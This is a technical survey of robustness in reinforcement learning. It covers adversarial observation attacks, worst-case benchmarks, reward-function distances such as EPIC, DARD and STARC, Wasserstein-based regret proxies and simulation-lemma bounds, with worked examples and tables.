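altered observation = observation + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

The fast gradient sign method moves every observed number up or down by the full permitted amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss, an error score. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested both, along with an attack that changes only the most influential inputs, in 192 combinations of attacks and defences on a lunar lander and a motorway driving task.

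Their benchmark plots return against ε and summarises the degradation as the area under the curve. It also reports results for the worst episodes, since an average can hide occasional crashes. Averaging the last three observations worked consistently well as a defence, but some common defences that clean up an observation before the policy receives it did more harm than the attacks. A fair test of a defence therefore includes a run without any attack, to show how much the defence alone lowers return.

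Even ε values aren't always comparable. Mohan and colleagues limit the change to each observed number separately for policies with discrete actions, but limit the overall length of the change for policies with continuous actions. In the driving task, which has 25 observed numbers, the first limit allows a change up to five times as long as the second for the same ε.

A measured worst-case score also depends on how well the attack searches for damaging perturbations. These attacks are designed to disrupt the policy at the current step, but the most damaging plan over an episode may be to steer the agent gradually into states where it performs badly. The true worst-case score can therefore be lower than the measured one.

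Gu and colleagues used a large language model as the adversary. They gave it the Ant robot's state and recent rewards, and prompted it to alter the state slightly when the reward had gone up. This lowered PPO's performance more than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8, the same range the model was allowed. That noise was already a fairly harsh baseline, because it is always positive and so adds an average offset of 0.5.

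Random tests suit a user who expects ordinary sensor errors and wants to know how much they usually reduce performance. Worst-case tests are more informative if someone might attack the system or if a single failure would be very damaging. A policy that withstands the worst disturbance within the limit can withstand all the others, but one that fails may still work well for years if nobody attacks it.

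### The average and the worst environment

An experimenter who tests a policy across many fixed environments faces the same choice. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six simulated robot tasks, each with up to three adjustable parameters. For Hopper, these are friction, torso mass and thigh mass. The benchmark lays an evenly spaced grid over the permitted values and runs the policy at every point. The average score is the mean result over the grid, and the worst-case score is the lowest result.

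Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five of the tasks. TD3, the standard algorithm, trained only with the reference parameters. Domain randomisation draws new parameters for every training episode, and M2TD3 trains against the parameters it estimates to be worst. RARL trains against an opponent that pushes the robot, and NR-MDP against one that interferes with its actions. They normalised the scores so that TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1 on each task:

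| Method | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation has the highest average score, and M2TD3 has the highest worst-case score. RARL scores higher than standard training in the worst environment but lower on average, which Zouitine and colleagues cite as an example of how a robust method can produce policies of little practical use. Scores can only be compared within a column, because each column uses its own difference between TD3 and M2TD3 as the unit.

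The table doesn't show how well the methods work in general. RARL and NR-MDP trained against pushes and altered actions, but the test changed masses and friction. The results also vary greatly between seeds. For example, on the humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3's worst-case score of 1.0 has a standard deviation of 3.32. The reference mass of Hopper's torso is 3.53, but the test range ends at 3.0, so TD3 was never tested with the torso mass it had trained on.

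*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the opposite failure, in which a method without protection against disturbed actions had a good average return but an extreme drop in the worst case.

A company with a thousand delivery robots carrying different loads might reasonably choose by the average, if the loads occur about as often in the test as in real use. An even grid gives a rare load the same weight as a common one. For a single machine that must not fall over and whose friction is unknown, the worst case is the better guide, but it depends heavily on the chosen range, and extending that range by one impossible value can change the ranking.

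Finding the worst case also takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows. With ten values per parameter, three parameters make 1,000 environments and ten parameters make ten billion. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) therefore uses an optimisation algorithm to search for bad parameter values during training, although it still uses a grid for the final test. With few episodes at each point, the lowest score on a grid will be partly due to bad luck, so the experimenter should rerun the apparent worst environment with new seeds.

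### Robust methods under stronger shifts

Chen and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, and their library contains 17 robust methods. In their main test, they froze policies from 14 of these methods and six standard ones, then ran them under 220 disturbances, mostly changes in physics. They sorted the disturbances into four levels, Q1 to Q4. For Hopper's gravity, Q1 means 0.9 or 1.1 times the normal value and Q4 means 0.6 or 1.4 times.

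The robust methods did better at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at Q1 to 5.1 at Q4, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Both groups got worse as the shifts grew. The levels only roughly order the shifts by size. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, changing the arm's body by a factor of 0.8 counts as Q1 and by 1.2 as Q2, though both are 20% from normal.

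The disturbance a method was designed for was a poor predictor of where it did best. In a separate test on Hopper, a method that trains against altered observations scored highest under both observation noise and action noise. Domain randomisation of physical parameters scored highest when the physics changed and when actions took effect late. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, the strongest methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores, a larger drop than any single disturbance caused.

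They also tested a large model that controls two robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They had trained it by imitation to put a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest setting, blurring the images cut the model's performance to 33% of normal, although by their measure it altered the images by only 13%. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance.

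Two of the disturbances were measured on the real robot, which had a delay of 83 milliseconds and errors of 0.020 radians in its commands. Both measurements fell at Q2, so the performance loss at Q2 is a better estimate of their effect in use than the loss at Q4.

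## EPIC and STARC: the distance between two reward functions

Like reward noise, a new goal at test time changes a frozen policy's score but not its behaviour, as long as the policy doesn't observe rewards. An experimenter can therefore compute the new score by applying the new reward function to recorded episodes, without running the agent again.

That score describes one policy in one environment, whereas a reward distance compares the two reward functions directly. Researchers developed such distances mainly for reward learning, to measure how close a reward function inferred from human judgements or demonstrations is to the true one. The same distances can measure a change of goal between training and test.

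### Different rewards with the same best policy

The average absolute difference between two reward functions is an unreliable measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes this difference large without changing which policy is best. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also points out that a reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

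Potential-based shaping causes a similar problem. Designers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. They can do this safely by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The potential might be higher nearer the goal, for example. Over an episode, nearly all of these terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first part shrinks to zero in a long episode, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form never changes the best policies, and that any other added term changes them for some reward and some dynamics.

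Training a policy on one reward function and scoring it with the other would avoid these problems. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object that this is slow and that a bad score may be due to the training algorithm. A good score can also mislead. Suppose the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and scores well, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst outcome.

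### EPIC in two steps

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which needs no policy training. It first puts each reward function into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · mean R(s′, A, S′) − mean R(s, A, S′) − γ · mean R(S, A, S′)

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The two middle terms are the average reward for leaving s′ and for leaving s, and the last is the average over all states and actions. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

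The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to the Pearson distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The Pearson distance used in EPIC is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by 10 doesn't change the distance.

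For a small example, take three places: an empty floor, an apple tree and a pear tree. The agent can stay where it is or move to either of the others, γ is 0.5, and all nine moves count equally. The original reward is 1 for any move that ends at the apple tree and 0 otherwise. Now double this reward and add shaping with potentials of 0 for the floor, 4 for the apple tree and 2 for the pear tree:

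| From | To floor | To apple tree | To pear tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Apple tree | −4 | 0 | −3 |
| Pear tree | −2 | 2 | −1 |

This reward is at distance 0 from the original, even though it looks like a different task. It gives a reward of 0 for staying at the apple tree and 1 for walking from the floor to the pears. Its standard form is 4/3 for every move to the apple tree and −2/3 for every other move. These values are exactly twice those in the standard form of the original reward (2/3 and −1/3), so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

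The next table compares this reward and three others with the original.

| New reward | Average absolute difference | Correlation of standard forms | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, doubled and shaped | 1.78 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for either fruit | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 for pears only | 0.67 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| −1 for apples | 0.67 | −1 | 1 |

Subtraction puts the equivalent reward furthest away. It also gives the same difference for wanting pears and for avoiding apples.

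An agent can lose nothing when the reward function changes, even if the EPIC distance between the two functions is nonzero. An agent that always goes to the apple tree still earns the maximum when either fruit counts, so its loss is zero at a distance of 0.50. The loss also depends on the direction of the change, although the EPIC distance is the same both ways. An agent trained to get either fruit might settle at the pear tree and earn nothing once only apples count.

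EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is hard to query. If a substitute that is easier to query is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most 0.05 more than its distance from the substitute.

### How well EPIC predicted returns

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, in which a simulated point mass moves around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions using four methods. Regression fits a network directly to the true rewards, and preference learning fits it to comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two are versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy. The researchers also designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one false goal, where it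 is higher than at the real goal.

They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored the policies with the true reward. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward for two coverage distributions, one from random actions and one from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

| Reward used for training | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
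|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those with a small EPIC distance from the true reward gave good returns and those with a large distance gave bad ones, even in the changed maze. This tests whether the reward transfers, not the policy, and a policy from the original maze runs into the moved wall. The distances did not correctly rank the good rewards, since the preference reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward but gave a better return in the changed maze. With only four learned rewards, the experiment supports using EPIC to tell good rewards from bad ones,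 but not to predict a return.

The AIRL results also show why a good policy is weak evidence of a good reward. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. But policies trained from scratch on AIRL's rewards failed.

EPIC was much faster than training policies. On a simpler task, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training the policies would have taken about four hours.

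### The regret bound

Regret here means the return lost, under one reward, by using the best policy for the other. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the reward used for scoring. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. It also requires the coverage distribution to include every transition that either best policy makes. K measures how well it does so: at every time step, no transition may be more than K times as probable under those policies as in the coverage distribution. A second version covers continuous spaces if the rewards change smoothly, with a Wasserstein distance in place of K.

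The bound holds for any dynamics that meet these conditions, so it can apply to an environment that nobody has tested. It is very loose, though. In the fruit example, K is 9 because the best policy ends up repeating one of the nine moves. For a distance of 0.50, the bound on regret under the apple reward exceeds 80, although no policy can earn more than 2. In practice, the bound guarantees only that regret approaches zero as the distance does.

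Gleave and colleagues conclude that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If the environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, and the reward depends only on the state, all policies have the same expected return. Regret is then zero however different the two reward functions are.

### Missing and impossible transitions

Mirage shows how much EPIC depends on the coverage distribution. The distance was only 0.017 under random behaviour, which rarely reached the false goal, and 0.00005 under expert behaviour, which almost never did. Only the mixture revealed the problem. Gleave and colleagues reply that any black-box test of a reward, including training a policy on it, misses errors on transitions that don't come up. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. When they deliberately chose poor coverage, confining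 the agent to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the good regression reward had a distance of 0.705, further from the truth than one of the AIRL rewards (0.558).

Even with good coverage, the standard form needs rewards for impossible transitions, because it pairs states at random. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function's training data contains no such event, so the function's reward for it is arbitrary. The paper's Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could follow from s and s′, then computes the Pearson distance as before.

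Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in a navigation task with bouncing balls and in Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. These are the results with random actions:

| Task | Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
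| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of 9.6 in the ball task and 82.4 in Reacher. Both rewards listed for the ball task were therefore good, but EPIC placed them about as far from the true reward as unrelated rewards. Impossible transitions caused this error. When the researchers included such transitions in training another regression reward, its EPIC distance was only 0.014. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the two listed rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, but the reward it placed only 0.014 farther away gave a return about 60% lower.

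EPIC deliberately includes impossible transitions, since a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in another environment. DARD lacks this protection because it assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unsuitable when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves a tiny distance per time step, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. EPIC seems safer for a hand-written reward that is well defined everywhere if the dynamics may change. DARD is usually better for a learned reward in a stable environment.

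### STARC and bounds from both sides

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC and DARD can both treat rewards as different when they are equivalent in a given environment. Suppose shaking a tree yields an apple or a pear with equal probability. One reward pays 1 for either fruit, and another pays 2 for the apple and 0 for the pear. Shaking is worth 1 on average under both, so they rank all policies identically, but EPIC treats them as different. Changing the rewards for impossible transitions doesn't affect the ranking either, but DARD still uses some of those rewards because one of its averages combines next states from two different starting points.

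Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. One version computes the standard form

C(s, a) = mean [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

Here S′ is a next state drawn from the actual dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as random actions. The result is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow that policy throughout. Averaging over real next states removes both the split between apple and pear and the impossible transitions. The method then divides each standard form by its size to remove scale, and measures the distance between the results.

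The regret in their theorems covers more than the best policies. Take any switch from one policy to another that the second reward rates at least as highly, and find the largest loss this can cause under the first reward, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst possible returns. For finite environments, Skalse and colleagues prove that

L · distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · distance

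where L and U are positive constants for the environment. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. This doesn't contradict the argument against lower bounds, because STARC is computed for a particular environment. In the one that moves the agent at random, the STARC distance between any two rewards that depend only on the state is zero.

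Worst-case regret can be far greater than the loss of a well-trained agent. In the fruit example, the apple reward is zero for both pears and bare floor, so switching from pears to bare floor doesn't lower it. If either fruit counts, that switch loses all the reward, even though the best policy for the apple reward is still optimal.

EPIC has neither bound in this form. Its own upper bound grows with the size of the reward function, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same reward. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss matters in proportion to what an agent could have earned, which seems right for comparing environments with different reward scales.

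The STARC paper compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and the regret of the best policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Changing how STARC measured size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873. STARC distances are therefore not all equally useful, even though they provably agree up to constant factors.

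In larger environments, researchers have to estimate STARC from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In Reacher, a shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but its estimated distance was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The rewards were ranked correctly, but treating 0.90 as an absolute distance would have meant rejecting a reward equivalent to the true one.

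STARC depends on the dynamics, but an experimenter can account for this by using samples from the test environment. If the dynamics change along with the reward, however, a reward distance measures only part of the shift, and the experimenter needs a distance that includes both.

### Sparse data

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) criticise STARC because estimating V takes repeated computation, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. They work instead on a weakness of EPIC and DARD, which need rewards for most pairs of states. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has 10,000 such pairs, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

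In an example with eight states, the rewards differed only in shaping, so the standard form should always have been 0. EPIC's values had a standard deviation of 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. SRRD, a distance proposed in the same paper, adds further averages over transitions that do occur in the data. Under the paper's assumptions, its upper bound on the remaining shaping is a third of EPIC's.

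They also used the distances to identify which of several agents had produced a set of recordings, by inferring a reward from each set and finding its nearest neighbours. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and more accurate than DARD in 24. In a simulated drone battle, for example, SRRD was 78% accurate and EPIC was 64% accurate with one method of inferring rewards.

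### Close rewards and good scores in 2026

EPIC is still in common use. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) scores models by the EPIC distance between their predictions of an agent's progress and the true values. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought the rewards given by models that judge images closer to the true rewards in every environment tested.

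*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a useful reward that is far from the true reward. In Reacher, the true reward depends on the fingertip's distance from the target, not on how the arm bends. A reward learned from demonstrations with one arm posture penalises other postures, so its EPIC distance from the true reward is high. Taking the maximum of the rewards for different postures lowered the distance.

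*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports the clearest negative result. It studies language models that write reward functions and revise the code based on how the trained policies perform. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But distance had almost no relation to the benchmark score within a task (a rank correlation of −0.08, and +0.08 on a set of other simulated robots). Revision did not bring the rewards closer either. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10.

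This is compatible with the PointMaze results, where EPIC separated good rewards from bad ones but did not rank the good ones. The study measured only the best reward from each round, which excluded most of the bad ones. It also drew its transitions from competent policies, which gives the kind of narrow coverage that Gleave and colleagues warn against. The benchmark score depends on how much a policy learns in a limited number of steps. A reward can be easy to learn from without being close to the reference, and the theorems about best policies don't cover that.

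The reference reward can also be wrong. On two of the study's tasks, walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy earned a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards.

When no trustworthy reference exists, an experimenter can compare a reward with human judgements. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how closely a reward function and a person agree when ranking pieces of behaviour. If they agree on two of three pairs and disagree on the third, with no ties, the coefficient is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to compare a learned reward with a known one, because training policies would take too much computation and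 would test only the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found that the coefficient helped people who were tuning rewards by hand. They still went through about 40 versions, so the paper also turns the coefficient into a training objective for learning a reward directly from human preferences.

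## Change-induced regret proxies: predicting loss from the distance between environments

An experimenter who could compute the distance between two environments might be able to predict how badly a policy will do in the second without testing it there. Reward distances such as EPIC can't do this for a worn motor or a slippery floor, because those change the dynamics. *CHIRPs* (Birkbeck, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) proposes a distance that covers both dynamics and rewards, and compares it with the performance that agents lost. CHIRP is short for change-induced regret proxy, a quantity that stands in for the loss a change will cause.

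### Wasserstein distance

Suppose a robot's push moves a box 10 cm or 20 cm, each with probability 0.5. After someone polishes the floor, the box moves 11 cm or 21 cm. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so the total variation distance between them is already 1, its maximum.

The Wasserstein distance treats probability like sand and measures the least work that turns one pile into the other:

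W(P, Q) = min Σ λ(x, y) · |x − y|

Here λ(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from outcome x to outcome y. The amounts leaving each x must add up to P(x), and the amounts arriving at each y must add up to Q(y). Moving 10 to 11 and 20 to 21 moves the probability an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 cm. Moving 10 to 21 and 20 to 11 moves it an average of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 9 = 10 cm. The distance is the smallest possible average, which is 1 cm. If every push sent the box 50 cm further than before, the distance would be 50 cm. This distance is also called the Kantorovich distance or the earth mover's distance.

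Birkbeck and colleagues estimate the distance between two environments by comparing their transitions. They pick a set of states and actions, carry out each action in both environments, and record the next state and the reward. Their estimate is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of results. This requires no training, but it does require a simulator that can start from any chosen state. On a real robot, the samples would have to come from an agent's behaviour, so the estimate would depend on which states the agent visits.

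A distance between environments must compare outcomes separately for each state and action. Suppose a fault swaps left and right on a grid. Over all cells and both actions, the agent still arrives in each cell as often as before, so comparing only the arrivals would give a distance near zero, even though the swap ruins policies trained without it.

### Scaled regret

The loss that Birkbeck and colleagues want to predict is what they call scaled optimal policy regret. For a change from environment A to environment B, where A has a single best policy, it is

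scaled regret = (best return in B − return in B of A's best policy) / (best return in B − worst return in B)

Suppose a policy earns 100 in A. In B, a new wall blocks the most valuable goal, so the best possible return is 60 and the worst is 10. If the old policy earns 50 in B, its scaled regret is (60 − 50) / (60 − 10) = 0.2. Its return has halved, but 40 of the 50 points it lost were unavoidable. Scaled regret is one minus a normalised test score that uses the worst possible policy, instead of random actions, as its zero point.

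It also depends on the direction of the change, as the loss did when a user's wish changed between apples and any fruit. The Wasserstein distance is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it can't predict both losses correctly when they differ.

### A grid and a robot arm

In the first test, an agent walks to a goal on a 20-by-20 grid, and its reward at each step is lower the further it is from the goal. Birkbeck and colleagues created 10,500 variants by moving the start and the goal. Each variant was small enough for them to calculate both the distance between environments and the scaled regret exactly. The Pearson correlation between the two, which measures how well they fit a straight line, was 0.875. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings, was 0.861.

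This is close to an ideal case for the method. The controls work the same way in every variant, so the test covers changes in start and goal but not in dynamics. Estimates from 15 state-action pairs were nearly as good as the full calculation over all 1,296, with an average error of −0.0025.

In a second, harder test, Birkbeck and colleagues trained 200 agents, 20 on each of ten tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as unlocking a door or pressing a handle. They then added increasingly large errors to the agents' observations and actions to imitate failing sensors and motors. Nobody can calculate the best and worst possible returns for these tasks, so they used the highest and lowest returns that any agent achieved instead.

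In MetaWorld, the correlation between distance and scaled regret was 0.60 (Pearson) and 0.70 (Spearman). A straight-line fit would account for about 36% of the variance in scaled regret, compared with 77% in the grid. One reason is that MetaWorld agents tend to either succeed or fail, so two changes at almost the same distance can have opposite results. The distance is still useful for a rough ranking of changes, and each estimate took about ten seconds.

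Sampling also required more care than in the grid. Birkbeck and colleagues first chose target rewards at random, then searched for states and actions that produced them, so that the sample included both valuable and worthless situations. The resulting estimates varied 14% less than those from uniformly random states and actions.

### Why a raw distance has no fixed meaning

In MetaWorld, agents lost all their performance at much smaller distances than in the grid. A Wasserstein distance depends on the units of whatever it compares. If a simulator records positions in centimetres instead of metres, the distance between two sets of positions grows a hundredfold, although no agent performs any worse. The calculation also includes rewards, so their scale matters too. Even with identical units, an error of 2 cm might ruin an attempt to insert a key but have no effect on pushing a large button.

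Birkbeck and colleagues therefore calibrate the distance by fitting a smooth curve to the measured distances and regrets in each benchmark. They then use the curve to convert any new distance into a predicted scaled regret. A predicted regret of 0.4 in the grid is then at least roughly comparable to one of 0.4 in MetaWorld.

Calibration requires measuring the regret of many agents first, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. It is worthwhile if many more changes to the same environment need grading afterwards. Calibration also can't reduce the scatter. A curve that always rises preserves the ranking of the distances, so the Spearman correlation stays the same.

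Some uses need only relative distances within one benchmark. Birkbeck and colleagues grouped the ten MetaWorld tasks by distance and trained one shared policy per group, while the task changed at random after about one episode in ten. By the end, these agents succeeded in 79.7% of episodes. A similar method that learned by trial and error which tasks should share a policy reached 64.7%, and a single policy for all tasks reached 64.9%. Because the agents kept learning, the result supports using the distance to judge which tasks are alike, but it doesn't show that the distance predicts how much a frozen policy will lose.

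### The simulation lemma

Unlike a correlation, which describes only the changes tested, the simulation lemma gives a guarantee. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. The lemma bounds how much a fixed policy's value, meaning its expected discounted return from a given state, can change between two environments.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R. At every state and action, the expected rewards in the two environments differ by at most e, and the total variation distance between the next-state distributions is at most d. Let Δ be the largest difference in the policy's value at any state. A value is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state, so the difference has three sources:

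- The immediate rewards differ by at most e.
- The change in dynamics moves at most d of the probability to other next states. No two states differ in value by more than R/(1 − γ), the return from earning R forever, so this costs at most γ · d · R/(1 − γ).
- The same next state can have a different value in the two environments. That difference is at most Δ, and it comes one step later, so it adds at most γΔ.

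Together these give

Δ ≤ e + γ · d · R/(1 − γ) + γΔ

Subtracting γΔ from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ e/(1 − γ) + γ · d · R/(1 − γ)²

Many papers, such as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), add up the absolute differences between the probabilities without halving the sum. Their version has an extra 2 in the denominator but is otherwise the same.

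### Three changes with the same bound

Consider a policy that earns 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now a change in the dynamics sends the agent somewhere else with probability 0.01, while the rewards of all states stay the same. With e = 0 and d = 0.01, the lemma allows a loss of

0.99 × 0.01 × 1 / 0.01² = 99

The actual loss depends on where the agent ends up.

If the 1% event ends all reward, as when the robot falls into a pit, the value satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 · V, so V is about 50.3. If the event makes the robot go one step without reward and then continue as before, V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.99 · V + 0.01 × 0.99 · V), so V is about 99.0. If the event can happen only in states the policy never visits, the value stays at 100.

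| What the 1% event does | New value | Loss | Loss the lemma allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends all reward | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| Costs one unpaid step | 99.0 | 1.0 | 99 |
| Happens only where the policy never goes | 100 | 0 | 99 |

No formula that uses only e, d, R and γ could tell these three cases apart. A better formula can improve the bound for the first, however. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1

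Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − d))

which gives 49.7 in the example, exactly the loss from the pit. The original lemma is looser because it counts a fresh 1% of misplaced probability at every step. After 200 steps that adds up to 200%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that the two environments still share, which is at least 0.99 to the power t after t steps, or 13% after 200 steps.

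The two bounds differ most for large shifts and long horizons. With d = 0.02, the original lemma bounds the loss at 198 for a policy with a value of 100, while the tight bound is 66.4. For very small shifts, the two bounds are nearly equal.

Experimenters often measure return over a fixed number of steps without discounting, and Lobel and Parr also cover this case. For 100 steps and d = 0.01, the older upper bound on the loss is 49.5 and theirs is 36.6.

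These bounds concern the drop in one policy's value, which is an absolute generalisation gap and differs from regret. If the 1% chance of falling into the pit is the same whatever the agent does, the old policy may still be optimal, with zero regret, even though its value has halved. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that was optimal before the change has a regret of at most twice the bound on the change in value.

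### Counting only the places a policy visits

The error in the third row of the table is the easiest to correct. It arises because the lemma uses the worst state anywhere in the environment, including those the policy never reaches. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also gives a version that compares the probabilities of whole episodes under the policy. If the policy never reaches the changed region, its episodes have the same probabilities in both environments, so the bound is zero.

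Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli (2021), in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*, prove a bound that is easier to apply. Over T steps, the total variation distance between the states a policy visits in two environments is at most

T × (average total variation distance between the next-state distributions)

with the average taken over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in one of the environments. Suppose a road junction changes so much that d = 0.5 there, nothing else changes, and the policy is at the junction in one step out of a thousand. For 100 steps, the bound is 100 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return can then fall by at most 5. Lobel and Parr's bound, which has to assume that every state might be like the junction, allows a loss of 98.

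Small errors may also fade over time. Mutti and colleagues prove a second bound, based on the Wasserstein distance, for policies that bring nearby states closer together at each step. If each step shrinks differences to at most 0.9 times their previous size, the distance between the visited states is at most ten times the largest one-step distance, however long the episode. This might describe a robot that corrects its balance after a small push, but not one on the edge of falling.

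A bound that counts only the states an agent visits depends on the agent's policy, as does Witty and colleagues' grading of states. This dependence helps when predicting one agent's loss but is a drawback when grading a benchmark that many agents will use.

### Bisimulation metrics

Total variation gives the pit and the unpaid step the same weight. A bisimulation metric weighs each change by its consequences. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, developed such metrics to compare states within one environment. In a common form, the distance between states s and s′ is

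D(s, s′) = max over actions of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

W is again the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, but it now uses D itself as the distance between states. This makes the definition circular, so a program starts with D = 0 everywhere and repeats the calculation until the values converge. The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance D between them.

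The same formula can compare a state in the old environment with its counterpart in the new one. In the example above, a state that earns 1 forever and a pit that earns nothing are 100 apart. If the 1% event leads to the pit, the distance between the old and new starting states satisfies D = 0.99 × (0.99 · D + 0.01 × 100), so D is 49.7. If the event leads to a single step without reward, D is 0.98. Both distances equal the actual losses. The match is exact only because the example is simple, but the metric does distinguish two changes that total variation can't.

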